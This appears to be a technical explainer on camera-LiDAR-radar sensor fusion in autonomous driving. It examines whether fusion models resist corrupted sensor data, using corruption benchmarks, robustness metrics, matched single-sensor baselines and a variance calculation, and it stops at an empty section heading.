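# Multimodal sensor fusion as a defence against corrupted sensor data in autonomous driving

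## Cameras, LiDAR, depth and how driving models combine them

Multimodal sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one description of a vehicle's surroundings. In autonomous driving, these are usually cameras and LiDAR (a laser scanner), often with radar as well. Each kind of sensor data is called a modality. Unlike a single-sensor model, which takes one modality, a fusion model takes two or more and produces one output, such as a list of nearby vehicles and their positions. Engineers fuse sensors to improve accuracy, and they also hope that one sensor will compensate when another gives poor data. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a widely used driving dataset, cites work for the claim that combining sensors provides redundancy against "sabotage, failure, adverse conditions and blind spots".

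That hope can be tested by checking whether a model with two sensors does better than a model with one when one sensor's data go bad. Accuracy on clean data doesn't settle this. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported 70.2 points out of 100 on the nuScenes test set for its camera-LiDAR model, against 60.3 for a strong LiDAR-only detector. Later models have passed both scores, and few people dispute that fusion helps when all the data are clean. But cameras and LiDAR do different jobs, so a model that has learned to use both may need good data from both.

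### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel. From this, a neural network can recognise objects by colour, texture and shape, and read signs and brake lights. The camera doesn't measure distance, and a small car nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one further off, so software has to infer distance from cues such as apparent size and foreshortening. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) point out in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* that speed also has to be inferred. Darkness, glare, fog, and water or dirt on the lens all degrade the picture. A lit LED traffic light can also appear dark in the image, because it flickers too fast for the eye to see and a short exposure can fall in the off phase.

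A LiDAR fires infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. The range is $R = c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\tau$ the round-trip time, so an echo after 133 nanoseconds puts a surface 20 metres away. Repeating this in many directions gives a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the sensor returns. The unit on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second, reaches about 70 metres and is accurate to about 2 centimetres. LiDAR works in the dark, but its points carry only the strength of the reflection, not colour. They also become sparse quickly with distance. Caesar and colleagues count up to 12,000 points on an object at 3 metres and no more than about 100 at 80 metres. Fog, rain and snow scatter the beam in both directions, so the returned power falls as $e^{-2\zeta R}$, where $\zeta$ is how strongly the air attenuates light, and distant objects disappear from the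 point cloud first. Dirt on the sensor window and dark, absorbent surfaces also reduce the number of points.

Automotive radar works like LiDAR but uses radio waves, at around 77 GHz. It measures range and, from the Doppler shift, how fast an object is approaching or receding. The nuScenes radars reach 250 metres and measure speed to within 0.1 km/h. Radar is weaker at measuring angle, so it places objects less precisely than LiDAR. Its returns are also sparser, and reflections off walls or guard rails can produce ghost targets, which are detections of objects that aren't there. Newer "4D" radars also measure height and return denser point clouds, which brings them closer to LiDAR.

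Chamber and track experiments mostly support the usual claim that bad weather hurts cameras and LiDAR but spares radar, because radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far longer than that of light. The 2026 review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that heavy rain (45 mm an hour) cuts LiDAR recognition distance by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%, while radar is relatively unaffected. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), however, found that radar also degraded outdoors. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, they pointed all three sensors at fixed targets in a field for two years, and the radar signal fell roughly in line with the rain rate. During one fog it kept falling all morning while visibility stayed constant, which they attributed to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. A few droplets on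 the camera's window in light rain reduced sharpness as much as a downpour did. Even if radar passes through foggy air well, water on a car's sensor covers may still weaken its signal.

### Three things called depth

"Depth" can mean three different things in this literature, and one of them involves no second sensor at all.

LiDAR measures distance directly, but only at sparse points. Researchers often project these points into the camera image to make a depth map, but most of the map's pixels stay empty. Liu and colleagues found that, with a 32-beam scanner, fewer than 5% of the camera's features line up with a LiDAR point.

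A dense depth map gives a distance for every pixel. It comes from a dedicated depth camera or, in much driving research, from a simulator that computes the distances from the geometry of the virtual scene. Simulated depth has no noise unless someone adds it, so good results with it show how much near-perfect depth helps a model, and depth from a real sensor may help much less.

A neural network can also estimate depth from camera images. Iqbal and colleagues describe recent estimators such as Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro as competitive with active sensors in normal conditions, but warn that their errors are silent, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. Estimated depth may well improve a model, but it is a poor source of redundancy because it is still camera data, and mud on the lens spoils both the image and the depth map computed from it. *Adversarial Robustness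 of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of some systems that estimate a dense depth map from a camera and a radar together, and use LiDAR only as the ground truth during training.

### One car through a camera-LiDAR detector

Suppose a white car stands 20 metres ahead. We can trace its sensor data through BEVFusion, which is typical enough to serve as a general example.

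The camera network shrinks each 256 × 704 image to a grid of 32 × 88 cells. For each cell, it computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes what that patch of the image looks like. A few of the cells cover the car. A separate LiDAR network divides the space around the vehicle into boxes 7.5 centimetres wide, computes features from the points inside them, and flattens the result vertically into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the road.

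To combine the two sets of features, the model needs calibration matrices. A sensor's extrinsic matrix describes its position and orientation on the vehicle, and converts its coordinates into the vehicle's. A camera's intrinsic matrix describes its optics, which determine the direction each pixel corresponds to. With these matrices, the model can convert a LiDAR point directly into a pixel position. It can't convert a pixel back into a 3D point in the same way, because a pixel defines only a ray, and the object could be anywhere along it.

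*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) introduced the workaround that BEVFusion uses. For every camera cell the network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the feature vector $\mathbf{c}$ at each distance $d$, scaled by that distance's probability $\alpha_d$:

$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d \mathbf{c}$$

If the network gives a weight of 0.7 to a depth of 20 metres and 0.2 to 20.5 metres, most of the car's appearance is placed at the correct point and a fainter copy at a point just behind it. Six cameras produce about 2 million of these points per frame. The model assigns each point to a square of the BEV grid and adds up the contents of each square.

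Each grid square around the car now has a camera vector and a LiDAR vector. BEVFusion joins them end to end (concatenation) and runs a few convolutional layers over the grid, partly to correct camera features that were slightly misplaced because the predicted depth was wrong. Finally, a detection head locates the centres of objects and estimates each object's size, heading and velocity. The output for the white car is a 3D box described by three numbers for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for heading.

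To save time, Liu and colleagues compute in advance which grid square each camera point belongs to. These assignments are valid only while the cameras stay exactly where they were at calibration.

### Early, mid-level and late fusion

BEVFusion is an example of mid-level fusion: each sensor has its own network, and the model combines intermediate features. (Many papers say "deep fusion" for the same thing.)

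Early fusion combines the data before that, in raw or near-raw form. For the white car, an early-fusion system would project the LiDAR points into the image, attach to each point the colour or class label of its pixel, and pass the decorated points to an ordinary LiDAR detector. PointPainting is the best-known method of this kind. The detector receives no image information where the LiDAR has no points.

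Late fusion runs two complete detectors, one for the camera and one for the LiDAR, and merges their detections. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes a version that projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and treats it as the same car if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set threshold. The system also needs a rule for when only one detector reports a car. If the rule requires both to agree, the system misses the car when either sensor fails, so adding the second sensor makes it more vulnerable to sensor failure.

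Papers do not use the fusion categories consistently. The review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that some researchers place PointPainting between early and feature-level fusion, because the labels it attaches are the output of an image network. Zhou and colleagues classify a model that concatenates features after two separate encoders as late fusion, but it would be mid fusion by the definitions in *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Comparing claims that "late fusion is more robust" across papers therefore requires checking where each model joins the two streams.

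### Tasks, datasets and scores

The white car was an example of 3D object detection, the focus of most robustness work. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, pedestrian or building to every pixel or point. Map construction produces a top-down map of fixed surroundings such as drivable area, crossings, stop lines and lane dividers. Segmentation and maps drawn as labelled grids are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

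Which sensor matters more depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 comparison, LiDAR-only models beat camera-only ones by a wide margin at detecting objects, but in mapping their camera-only model reached 56.6 mIoU and the best LiDAR-only model 48.6. Lane paint is flat, so a laser scanner has little to measure. A fusion model's dominant sensor is the one its output mostly depends on, and it need not be the same for a detector and a mapper on the same vehicle.

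Most of the evidence comes from three public datasets. *Are We Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger and colleagues, 2012) introduced KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) presented the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. The KITTI sizes below come from its benchmark page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*.

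| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 cameras, 1 LiDAR | 6 cameras, 1 LiDAR, 5 radars | 5 cameras, 5 LiDARs |
| Size | 7,481 training and 7,518 test samples | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 1,150 scenes of 20 s |
| LiDAR points per frame | about 120,000 | about 34,000 | about 177,000 |
| Night and rain | no | yes | yes |
| A detection counts if | the 3D boxes overlap enough | the centres are close enough | the 3D boxes overlap enough (centres for signs) |

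The matching rule in the last row can change how detectors rank. A predicted box for a pedestrian that is half a metre off may not overlap the true box at all, so a rule based on overlap gives it no credit. This penalises camera-only detectors most, because cameras estimate distance poorly. When Caesar and colleagues switched from overlap to centre distance, a camera-only detector that had ranked below two LiDAR detectors on bicycles ranked above them.

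Mean average precision (mAP) builds on two quantities. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the model reports. Lowering the confidence needed to report an object raises recall and usually costs precision; average precision is the area under the curve that results. nuScenes averages it over ten object classes and over four limits on centre distance, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five average errors for the objects found, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (whether a person is sitting or standing, say):

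$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, \text{error}_i)\big)\Big]$$

Two entries from 2019 show what LiDAR adds. PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR, and MonoDIS, which uses only cameras, had nearly equal mAP, at 30.5 and 30.4. But MonoDIS misplaced its boxes by 0.74 metres on average and got speeds wrong by 1.55 m/s, against 0.52 metres and 0.32 m/s for PointPillars. Its NDS was also lower, at 38.4 against 45.3. This gap is roughly what one would expect, because cameras measure neither distance nor speed. Both models have since been far surpassed, and BEVFusion more than doubled their mAP within three years.

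### Kinds of bad data

Corruption is any unintended degradation of sensor data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, by Yu, Tao and colleagues, shows an example from a commercial vehicle on a rainy day. Two cars stand side by side, and the white one is covered in LiDAR points while the black one has almost none, because its wet, dark surface reflected too little light. The camera was unaffected, so this is single-source corruption, where a second sensor ought to help. Fog is a common-cause corruption because it degrades camera and LiDAR together.

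Sensor failure is the extreme case, in which a modality's data stops arriving altogether, as when a computer malfunction cuts off a camera's feed. Safety engineers use "failure" more narrowly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, where a fault is an abnormal condition (a weakening laser diode), an error is the wrong value it leads to (missing points), and a failure is the loss of an intended function (the car no longer detects obstacles). Strictly speaking, fog is not a fault, because the sensor is working as built, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it.

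Misalignment is an error in the relative position or timing of two sensors' data, and it can occur even when each stream looks perfect by itself. A bumpy road can knock a camera slightly out of its calibrated position. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that one degree of rotation between camera and LiDAR shifts an object 100 metres away by 1.75 metres, about the width of a car. Timing can also go wrong. Yu and colleagues report that a bad connection can leave one sensor's frame stuck for over a minute while the other sensor's data keep updating. Fusion introduces this problem, because a single-sensor model has no second stream to align.

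An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change that an attacker makes to the sensor data or the scene. Zhou and colleagues include motion blur among their attacks because earlier work had shown that sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser can produce it. A pothole can also blur an image, and the pixels may look much the same, but an attacker can time the blur for when a pedestrian is on the crossing.

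## Making a fair comparison between fusion and single-sensor models

To find out what a second sensor adds, one has to compare the fusion model with a model that lacks that sensor. Yu and colleagues close their benchmark paper with two tests of this kind. With clean data from both sensors, a fusion model should clearly beat a model that uses either sensor alone. With one sensor disrupted, it should do no worse than a model that uses only the other sensor. If $S$ is a model's score, $c$ and $l$ are clean camera and LiDAR data, and a tilde marks disrupted data, the first test is

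$$S_{\text{fusion}}(c,l) \gg \max\{S_{\text{cam}}(c),\, S_{\text{LiDAR}}(l)\}$$

and the second is

$$S_{\text{fusion}}(c,\tilde l) \ge S_{\text{cam}}(c), \qquad S_{\text{fusion}}(\tilde c,l) \ge S_{\text{LiDAR}}(l)$$

The single-sensor models in the second test get clean data. An engineer could always unplug the bad sensor and run the single-sensor model, so a fusion model that scores lower than the single-sensor model is worse than having no second sensor. The test is still easy to pass. If the camera-only model scores 34 mAP, a fusion model can drop from 68 to 34 and pass. The test also doesn't cover fog, which leaves no clean sensor. In that case, the natural comparison is with each single-sensor model in the same fog.

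Yu and colleagues tested two single-sensor detectors, CenterPoint (LiDAR) and DETR3D (cameras), alongside four fusion models. One of the four is also called BEVFusion, but a different group published it. This BEVFusion averaged 31.6 mAP over three kinds of LiDAR disruption, while DETR3D scored 34.9 with clean cameras, so it fails the second test. It passes on NDS, scoring 50.8 against DETR3D's 43.4, probably because NDS also rewards accurate boxes, which the surviving LiDAR points still help with. Anyone applying the test therefore has to choose the metric beforehand.

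The two tests need camera-only, LiDAR-only and fused models of equal quality, plus runs of the fused model with each sensor disrupted. Few papers include all of these. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five fusion detectors only with one another, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did the same in *MSC-Bench* with six fusion detectors and four fusion models for map construction. Both papers aimed to rank fusion designs, which does not require a single-sensor baseline. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) covers half of the second test. It compares BEVFusion, run on corrupted camera images, with BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version. The fused model performs better under most camera corruptions, but not in darkness.

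### Scores for robustness

The usual starting point is average corrupted accuracy, as defined by Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They run the model on each of $N$ corruptions at five severities and take the mean:

$$\text{mAP}_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{mAP}_{c,s}$$

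The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of clean accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{mAP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A retention score is the share of clean performance that remains under corruption, or $1-\text{RCE}$. Yu and colleagues call it $R$, Beemelmanns and colleagues call it resistance ability, and MSC-Bench calls it the resilience score. The last two apply the same idea with three severities and, for detectors, NDS.

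Relative scores can rank a weak model above a strong one. In Dong and colleagues' results on nuScenes data, the early LiDAR detector PointPillars falls from 27.69 to 23.42 mAP, an RCE of 15.4%, while CenterPoint falls from 59.28 to 49.81, an RCE of 16.0%. PointPillars is therefore more robust by RCE, although its corrupted score is less than half of CenterPoint's. It finds fewer objects in clean data, so it has fewer to lose. The same happens with fusion models. Yu and colleagues report higher retention for PointAugmenting than for MVX-Net (0.68 against 0.62), but MVX-Net has the higher mAP under disruption (37.7 against 31.9).

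Beemelmanns and colleagues add a second relative score, which divides a model's corrupted accuracy $M$ by that of a baseline model under the same corruption:

$$\text{RRA}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} M_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} M^{\text{base}}_{c,s}} - 1$$

Comparing each model's accuracy under corruption with a baseline model's avoids the problem, because the score doesn't use clean accuracy. Among the four map-construction models in MSC-Bench, HIMap has the lowest retention, at 50.3%, and MapTR the highest, at 55.9%. But HIMap's clean accuracy is 74.3 mAP and MapTR's is 62.5, so HIMap still has the higher average under corruption, about 37.4 mAP against 34.9. With MapTR as the baseline, HIMap scores 4.3% better. For detectors, both benchmarks use BEVFusion as the baseline. If they used a LiDAR-only detector instead, the score would measure what the camera contributes.

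Retention also depends heavily on the benchmark. BEVFusion has a clean NDS of 71.44 in both papers, but it keeps 83.0% of that score in Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests and 54.9% in MSC-Bench. Part of the reason may be that eleven of MSC-Bench's sixteen corruptions affect both sensors, compared with five of ten in the other benchmark. Six of those eleven pair a camera fault with a separate LiDAR fault, and the other benchmark has no such pairs. The fusion detector DeepInteraction ranks below BEVFusion in Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests but above it in MSC-Bench. A retention figure such as 83% therefore means little without the list of corruptions used to measure it.

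### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C

Dong and colleagues' benchmark is the one that later papers cite most often in this area, and it includes single-sensor models. It has 27 corruptions in five groups:

- four kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight);
- ten sensor corruptions, such as missing points, a lost part of the LiDAR's field of view, and image noise;
- three from motion, including errors in correcting the point cloud for the car's own movement;
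- eight that change individual objects, by removing or shifting their points or by deforming their shape;
- two misalignments, in space and in time.

The 27 corruptions, at five severities each, make 135 test conditions. Dong and colleagues used software to apply the corruptions to the validation sets of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and called the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions, partly because KITTI lacks the vehicle-position and timing data that two of the three missing corruptions need.

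The benchmark covers 24 models: eleven on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. Some designs, such as PointPillars, count more than once because each dataset needs its own trained version. Waymo had no public trained models, so the researchers trained one LiDAR, one camera and one fusion detector on part of the data.

The published averages favour fusion on nuScenes-C. Corruption lowers the mAP of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint from 59.28 to 49.81, a loss of 16.0%, and that of the fusion detector BEVFusion from 68.45 to 61.03, a loss of 10.8%. On KITTI-C, where the score is average precision (AP) for cars of moderate difficulty, the fusion detector Focals Conv scores higher than the LiDAR detector PV-RCNN on clean data (85.88 against 84.39) but lower on corrupted data (71.87 against 72.59).

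But these averages cover different corruptions. Nobody can test a LiDAR-only model on image noise, so CenterPoint's average covers 21 rows and BEVFusion's covers 27. Dong and colleagues warn that the averages are not directly comparable. One remedy is to recompute the fusion averages on the rows that both models share, which gives about 60.5 for BEVFusion and 71.3 for Focals Conv.

Comparing the models only on shared rows still favours fusion slightly, because it leaves out the corruptions that affect only the fusion model. Camera noise, motion blur in the images and spatial misalignment between the two sensors don't affect a LiDAR-only detector, so it should get its clean score on those rows. The last column below includes them with that score. It omits temporal misalignment on nuScenes-C, because the stuck sensor there may be the LiDAR.

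| | Clean | Published average | Shared corruptions | Loss on shared | Including camera and calibration corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes-C (mAP)** | | | | | |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 59.28 | 49.81 | 49.8 | 16.0% | 51.6 |
| BEVFusion (fusion) | 68.45 | 61.03 | 60.5 | 11.6% | 61.5 |
| **KITTI-C (AP, cars)** | | | | | |
| PV-RCNN (LiDAR) | 84.39 | 72.59 | 72.6 | 14.0% | 75.0 |
| Focals Conv (fusion) | 85.88 | 71.87 | 71.3 | 16.9% | 71.9 |

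After the recalculation, BEVFusion still loses a smaller share than CenterPoint on nuScenes-C, and Focals Conv still loses a larger share than PV-RCNN on KITTI-C. But the KITTI-C gap grows from 0.7 points in the published averages to 3.2 in the last column.

The KITTI-C ranking deserves little weight because it depends on the results for snow, rain and fog. Without those three, Focals Conv leads on the remaining shared corruptions by 77.2 to 74.7. An average that weights every corruption equally depends on which corruptions the benchmark's designers included. Of the 27 in the full set, 13 damage only the LiDAR data and four damage only the camera images, but these counts don't reflect how often either sensor fails on the road. Someone choosing sensors for a particular vehicle could instead weight the result for each corruption by how common that problem is where the vehicle will drive.

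*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports a fusion detector that averages 68.5 mAP on nuScenes-C, about what BEVFusion scored on clean data. Its clean score is 74.9 and its RCE is 8.55%. The average covers 21 corruptions, but not the same 21 as CenterPoint's average, because it includes camera noise and leaves out moving and deformed objects and misalignment. BEVFusion averages 61.35 on the same rows, so fusion has improved by about 7 points since the 2023 scores. The paper has no LiDAR-only version of the new detector, and its table still uses CenterPoint and PointPillars as the LiDAR baselines. The results therefore show that fusion models have improved a great deal, but not how much of the robustness comes from having two sensors.

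### What has to match

The most important thing to match is the LiDAR backbone, the network that turns points into features. In Yu and colleagues' tests on clean nuScenes data, BEVFusion reaches 71.4 NDS and CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, reaches 65.0. Adding cameras accounts for only about 2 points of this 6.4-point difference. The rest comes from a better LiDAR detector, since BEVFusion's own LiDAR-only version, the baseline in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, already reaches 69.28.

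A baseline's name isn't enough to identify it, since CenterPoint's mAP on clean data is 56.8 in Yu and colleagues' paper and 59.28 in Dong and colleagues'.

A matched baseline also shows at what distances the cameras help. Narayanan and colleagues compare BEVFusion with its own LiDAR-only backbone at different distances. Fusion adds 1.4 mAP within 20 metres, 4.2 between 20 and 30 metres, and 7.3 beyond 30 metres, where LiDAR points are sparse. A single overall figure does not show this variation, and a slow delivery robot and a motorway truck would need results for different distances.

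A fair comparison also has to account for image size and the image network. The fusion detector CMT is the most robust model both in MSC-Bench and in Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests. It takes images of 1600 × 640 pixels, nearly six times as many pixels as BEVFusion's 704 × 256. It also has a different image network, and its designers trained it with modalities missing at random. Any of these differences could explain part of its lead, and neither benchmark separates their effects.

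Training data matter at least as much, because a model handles a corruption more easily if it was trained on it. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained its model and all the models it was compared with on clean nuScenes data only, then tested them on corruptions absent from that data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes retraining every baseline in one common setting, but each baseline kept its own backbone and detection head, so the networks still differed.

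The single-sensor and fused versions must also use the same augmentation, which alters training samples to add variety. Any test-time augmentation, such as running the model on mirrored inputs and merging the detections, must match too, because it can raise a score with no change in the sensors. So must the number of frames, since a model that sees a short clip, such as the eight-frame clips MambaFusion uses, can fill in what a bad frame lacks from earlier frames.

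### One detector with and without its camera

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a matched comparison. It tests camera-only, LiDAR-only and fused versions of its detector, RoboDistill, on nuScenes-C. On clean data, the three versions score 53.27, 65.08 and 70.52 mAP respectively, so fusion leads LiDAR alone by 5.4 points.

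Averaged over the 21 corruptions that apply to a LiDAR-only model, the results are 62.1 for the LiDAR-only version and 65.2 for the fused one. Fusion's lead has shrunk to 3.1 points because it lost 7.6% of its clean score, against 4.6% for LiDAR alone. An earlier comparison of CenterPoint and BEVFusion on the same benchmark had suggested that fusion was more robust, but BEVFusion's better LiDAR network probably explains part of that difference.

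On the second test, the fused version stays above the clean LiDAR-only score of 65.08 under all four camera-only corruptions. When only the LiDAR data are corrupted, it beats the clean camera-only score of 53.27 under eleven of thirteen corruptions. The two exceptions are a lost field of view (47.34) and errors in motion compensation (48.34). Each score under corruption is a mean over five severities, so the model may also fail this test at the highest severities of other corruptions.

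These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. Song and colleagues pretrained the image network on driving images with the benchmark's own corruptions applied at all five severities, so the camera side had already been trained on the corruptions used in the test. Their motion-compensation row also looks doubtful, because all three sizes of the fused model have identical scores for it on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, although Dong and colleagues left that corruption out of KITTI-C. Dropping the row barely changes the comparison, with fusion then losing 6.4% and LiDAR alone 3.7%.

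### Severity and simulated data

Two papers can both report results on "fog" or "nuScenes-C" but use different tests. Dong and colleagues grade each corruption from 1 to 5, and Song and colleagues point out that these levels don't correspond to physical units such as visibility. Beemelmanns and colleagues set their three fog levels at 300, 150 and 50 metres of visibility and their snow levels at 5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour, so a reader can at least ask whether a vehicle would be allowed to drive in such conditions.

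Sometimes severities differ within a single table. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) lists a new method at 63.23 mAP on nuScenes-C, next to an older fusion model at 63.90. The older figure averages all five severities, while the new one covers only severity 2, according to the caption. The paper's own baseline, 62.23, is also at severity 2, so that comparison is fair. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) uses eight corruptions at three severities, so its averages aren't comparable with the 2023 ones either.

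All these benchmarks consist mostly of good recordings altered by software. This helps with comparison because every model is tested on the same scene with and without the fault, and the correct answers stay the same. Dong and colleagues report that their simulated weather gives results consistent with real bad-weather data, but they concede that a gap remains and that real problems often occur together. For example, an unusual object may appear in a snowstorm, but their benchmark applies only one corruption at a time.

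Some simulated faults are more realistic than others. To imitate a dirty lens, Yu and colleagues sprayed mud on transparent film, held it over a camera, photographed the spots against a white background and pasted them into the nuScenes and Waymo images. Their simulation of a LiDAR that misses dark, wet cars is much cruder. It deletes an object's points with a probability of one half, whatever the object's colour or distance. They also applied every fault to the whole dataset, although they describe such faults as rare. Their scores therefore estimate how well a model detects objects once a fault is present. Estimating how often faults occur would require fault records from real vehicles.

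## Calculating when a second sensor reduces error

In the matched comparison above, RoboDistill's fused version lost more of its clean score than its LiDAR-only version did, even though it had more data. A calculation with two distance estimates shows how adding a second sensor can increase error, and how inaccurate one sensor has to be before this happens.

### Averaging two distance estimates

Suppose a LiDAR and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead. Both estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero, and the errors are independent. The LiDAR's errors have variance $L$ and the camera's have variance $C$. (Variance is the average squared error, so its square root gives the typical size of an error.) A simple fusion model takes a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the LiDAR and $1-w$ on the camera. The variance of the fused estimate is

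$$F(w) = w^2L + (1-w)^2C$$

Setting the derivative, $2wL - 2(1-w)C$, to zero gives the best weight and the lowest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{C}{L+C}, \qquad F(w^*) = \frac{LC}{L+C}$$

This minimum is below both $L$ and $C$, so even a poor camera helps a little if the weight is right. With $L=1$ and $C=4$, the best weight on the LiDAR is 0.8 and the fused variance is also 0.8. If a variance of 1 means a typical error of 10 centimetres, adding the camera reduces the error to about 9 centimetres.

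### Fixed weights under corruption

Now suppose that training has set the weight at 0.8 and nothing changes it afterwards. The table gives error variances, so lower is better.

| | LiDAR alone | Camera alone | Fused, weight fixed at 0.8 | Fused, weight re-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Camera corrupted | 1 | 40 | 2.24 | 0.98 |
| LiDAR corrupted | 10 | 4 | 6.56 | 2.86 |
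| Both ten times worse | 10 | 40 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

When either sensor is corrupted, the fixed-weight model does worse than the clean sensor alone, so it fails the second test from the previous section. When both variances grow by the same factor, 0.8 is still the best weight, but the fused error also grows by that factor.

Fusion becomes worse than the LiDAR alone when $w^2L + (1-w)^2C > L$. Moving the LiDAR terms to one side and dividing by $1-w$ gives the break-even ratio:

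$$\frac{C}{L} > \frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

At $w=0.8$ the ratio is 9, so adding the camera increases the error once its variance passes 9. With equal weights the ratio is only 3. If the LiDAR is corrupted instead, the ratio becomes $(2-w)/w$, or 1.5 at $w=0.8$, so fusion is worse than the camera alone once the LiDAR's variance passes 6. Fusion that relies mostly on one sensor can therefore reduce error even when the second sensor is much noisier, but it is worse than the second sensor alone as soon as the dominant sensor is moderately noisier.

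Choosing a new weight solves this only if that weight is accurate. With the camera's variance at 40, the weight on the LiDAR has to be above 0.951 for fusion to beat the LiDAR alone, and the best possible gain is 2.4%. Switching off the camera therefore loses almost no accuracy and avoids the risk of a wrong weight. *TriFusion-AE* (Neogi, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that fusion always beats LiDAR alone, but this holds only near the best weight, and Neogi's own fusion model did worse than the LiDAR-only model under weak noise.

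### Errors that both sensors share

If the two errors have correlation $r$, the fused variance gains a third term:

$$F(w) = w^2L + (1-w)^2C + 2w(1-w)\,r\sqrt{LC}$$

When both sensors have the same variance $V$ and their errors have correlation $r$, the lowest fused variance is $V(1+r)/2$. Independent errors halve the variance, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter, and at $r=1$ the second sensor adds nothing. When the variances differ, a lower correlation is enough to remove the benefit. With a LiDAR variance of $L=1$, a camera variance of $C=4$ and a LiDAR weight of $w=0.8$, the fused variance is $0.8+0.64r$, so above a correlation of about 0.31 fusion is worse than the LiDAR alone, even with no corruption. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the camera is zero.

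Fog can degrade more than one sensor at once. Possenti and colleagues point out that calibration and software faults can also break the assumption that sensors degrade independently.

Camera and LiDAR errors overlap even in ordinary recordings. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes validation set. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the LiDAR detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed about 21%. The actual 31.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between their misses. This correlation is 0.16 for objects within 10 metres and 0.51 for those beyond 50 metres. Some overlap is expected, since distant or hidden objects are hard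 for any sensor on the same roof to detect, and Cao and colleagues also counted a badly placed bounding box as a miss.

For rare failures, a small correlation matters a great deal. Suppose each of two detectors misses an object with a small probability $p$, and the system misses it only if both do. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that the probability of a joint miss is then approximately

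$$p_{\text{both}} \approx rp + p^2$$

If each detector misses one object in a thousand ($p = 0.001$), two independent detectors both miss one in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to 11 in a million. If the correlation of 0.40 also held for failures this rare, both would miss about 400 in a million, only 2.5 times fewer than a single detector misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of networks that classified the same small images. When five networks each saw a 3D digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. They caution that these toy results don't carry over directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. They also calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much test data as proving the safety of the whole system directly. Multiplying two sensors' failure rates in a safety argument is valid only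 if the failures are independent, and checking that takes a very large amount of test data.

### A bounded attacker

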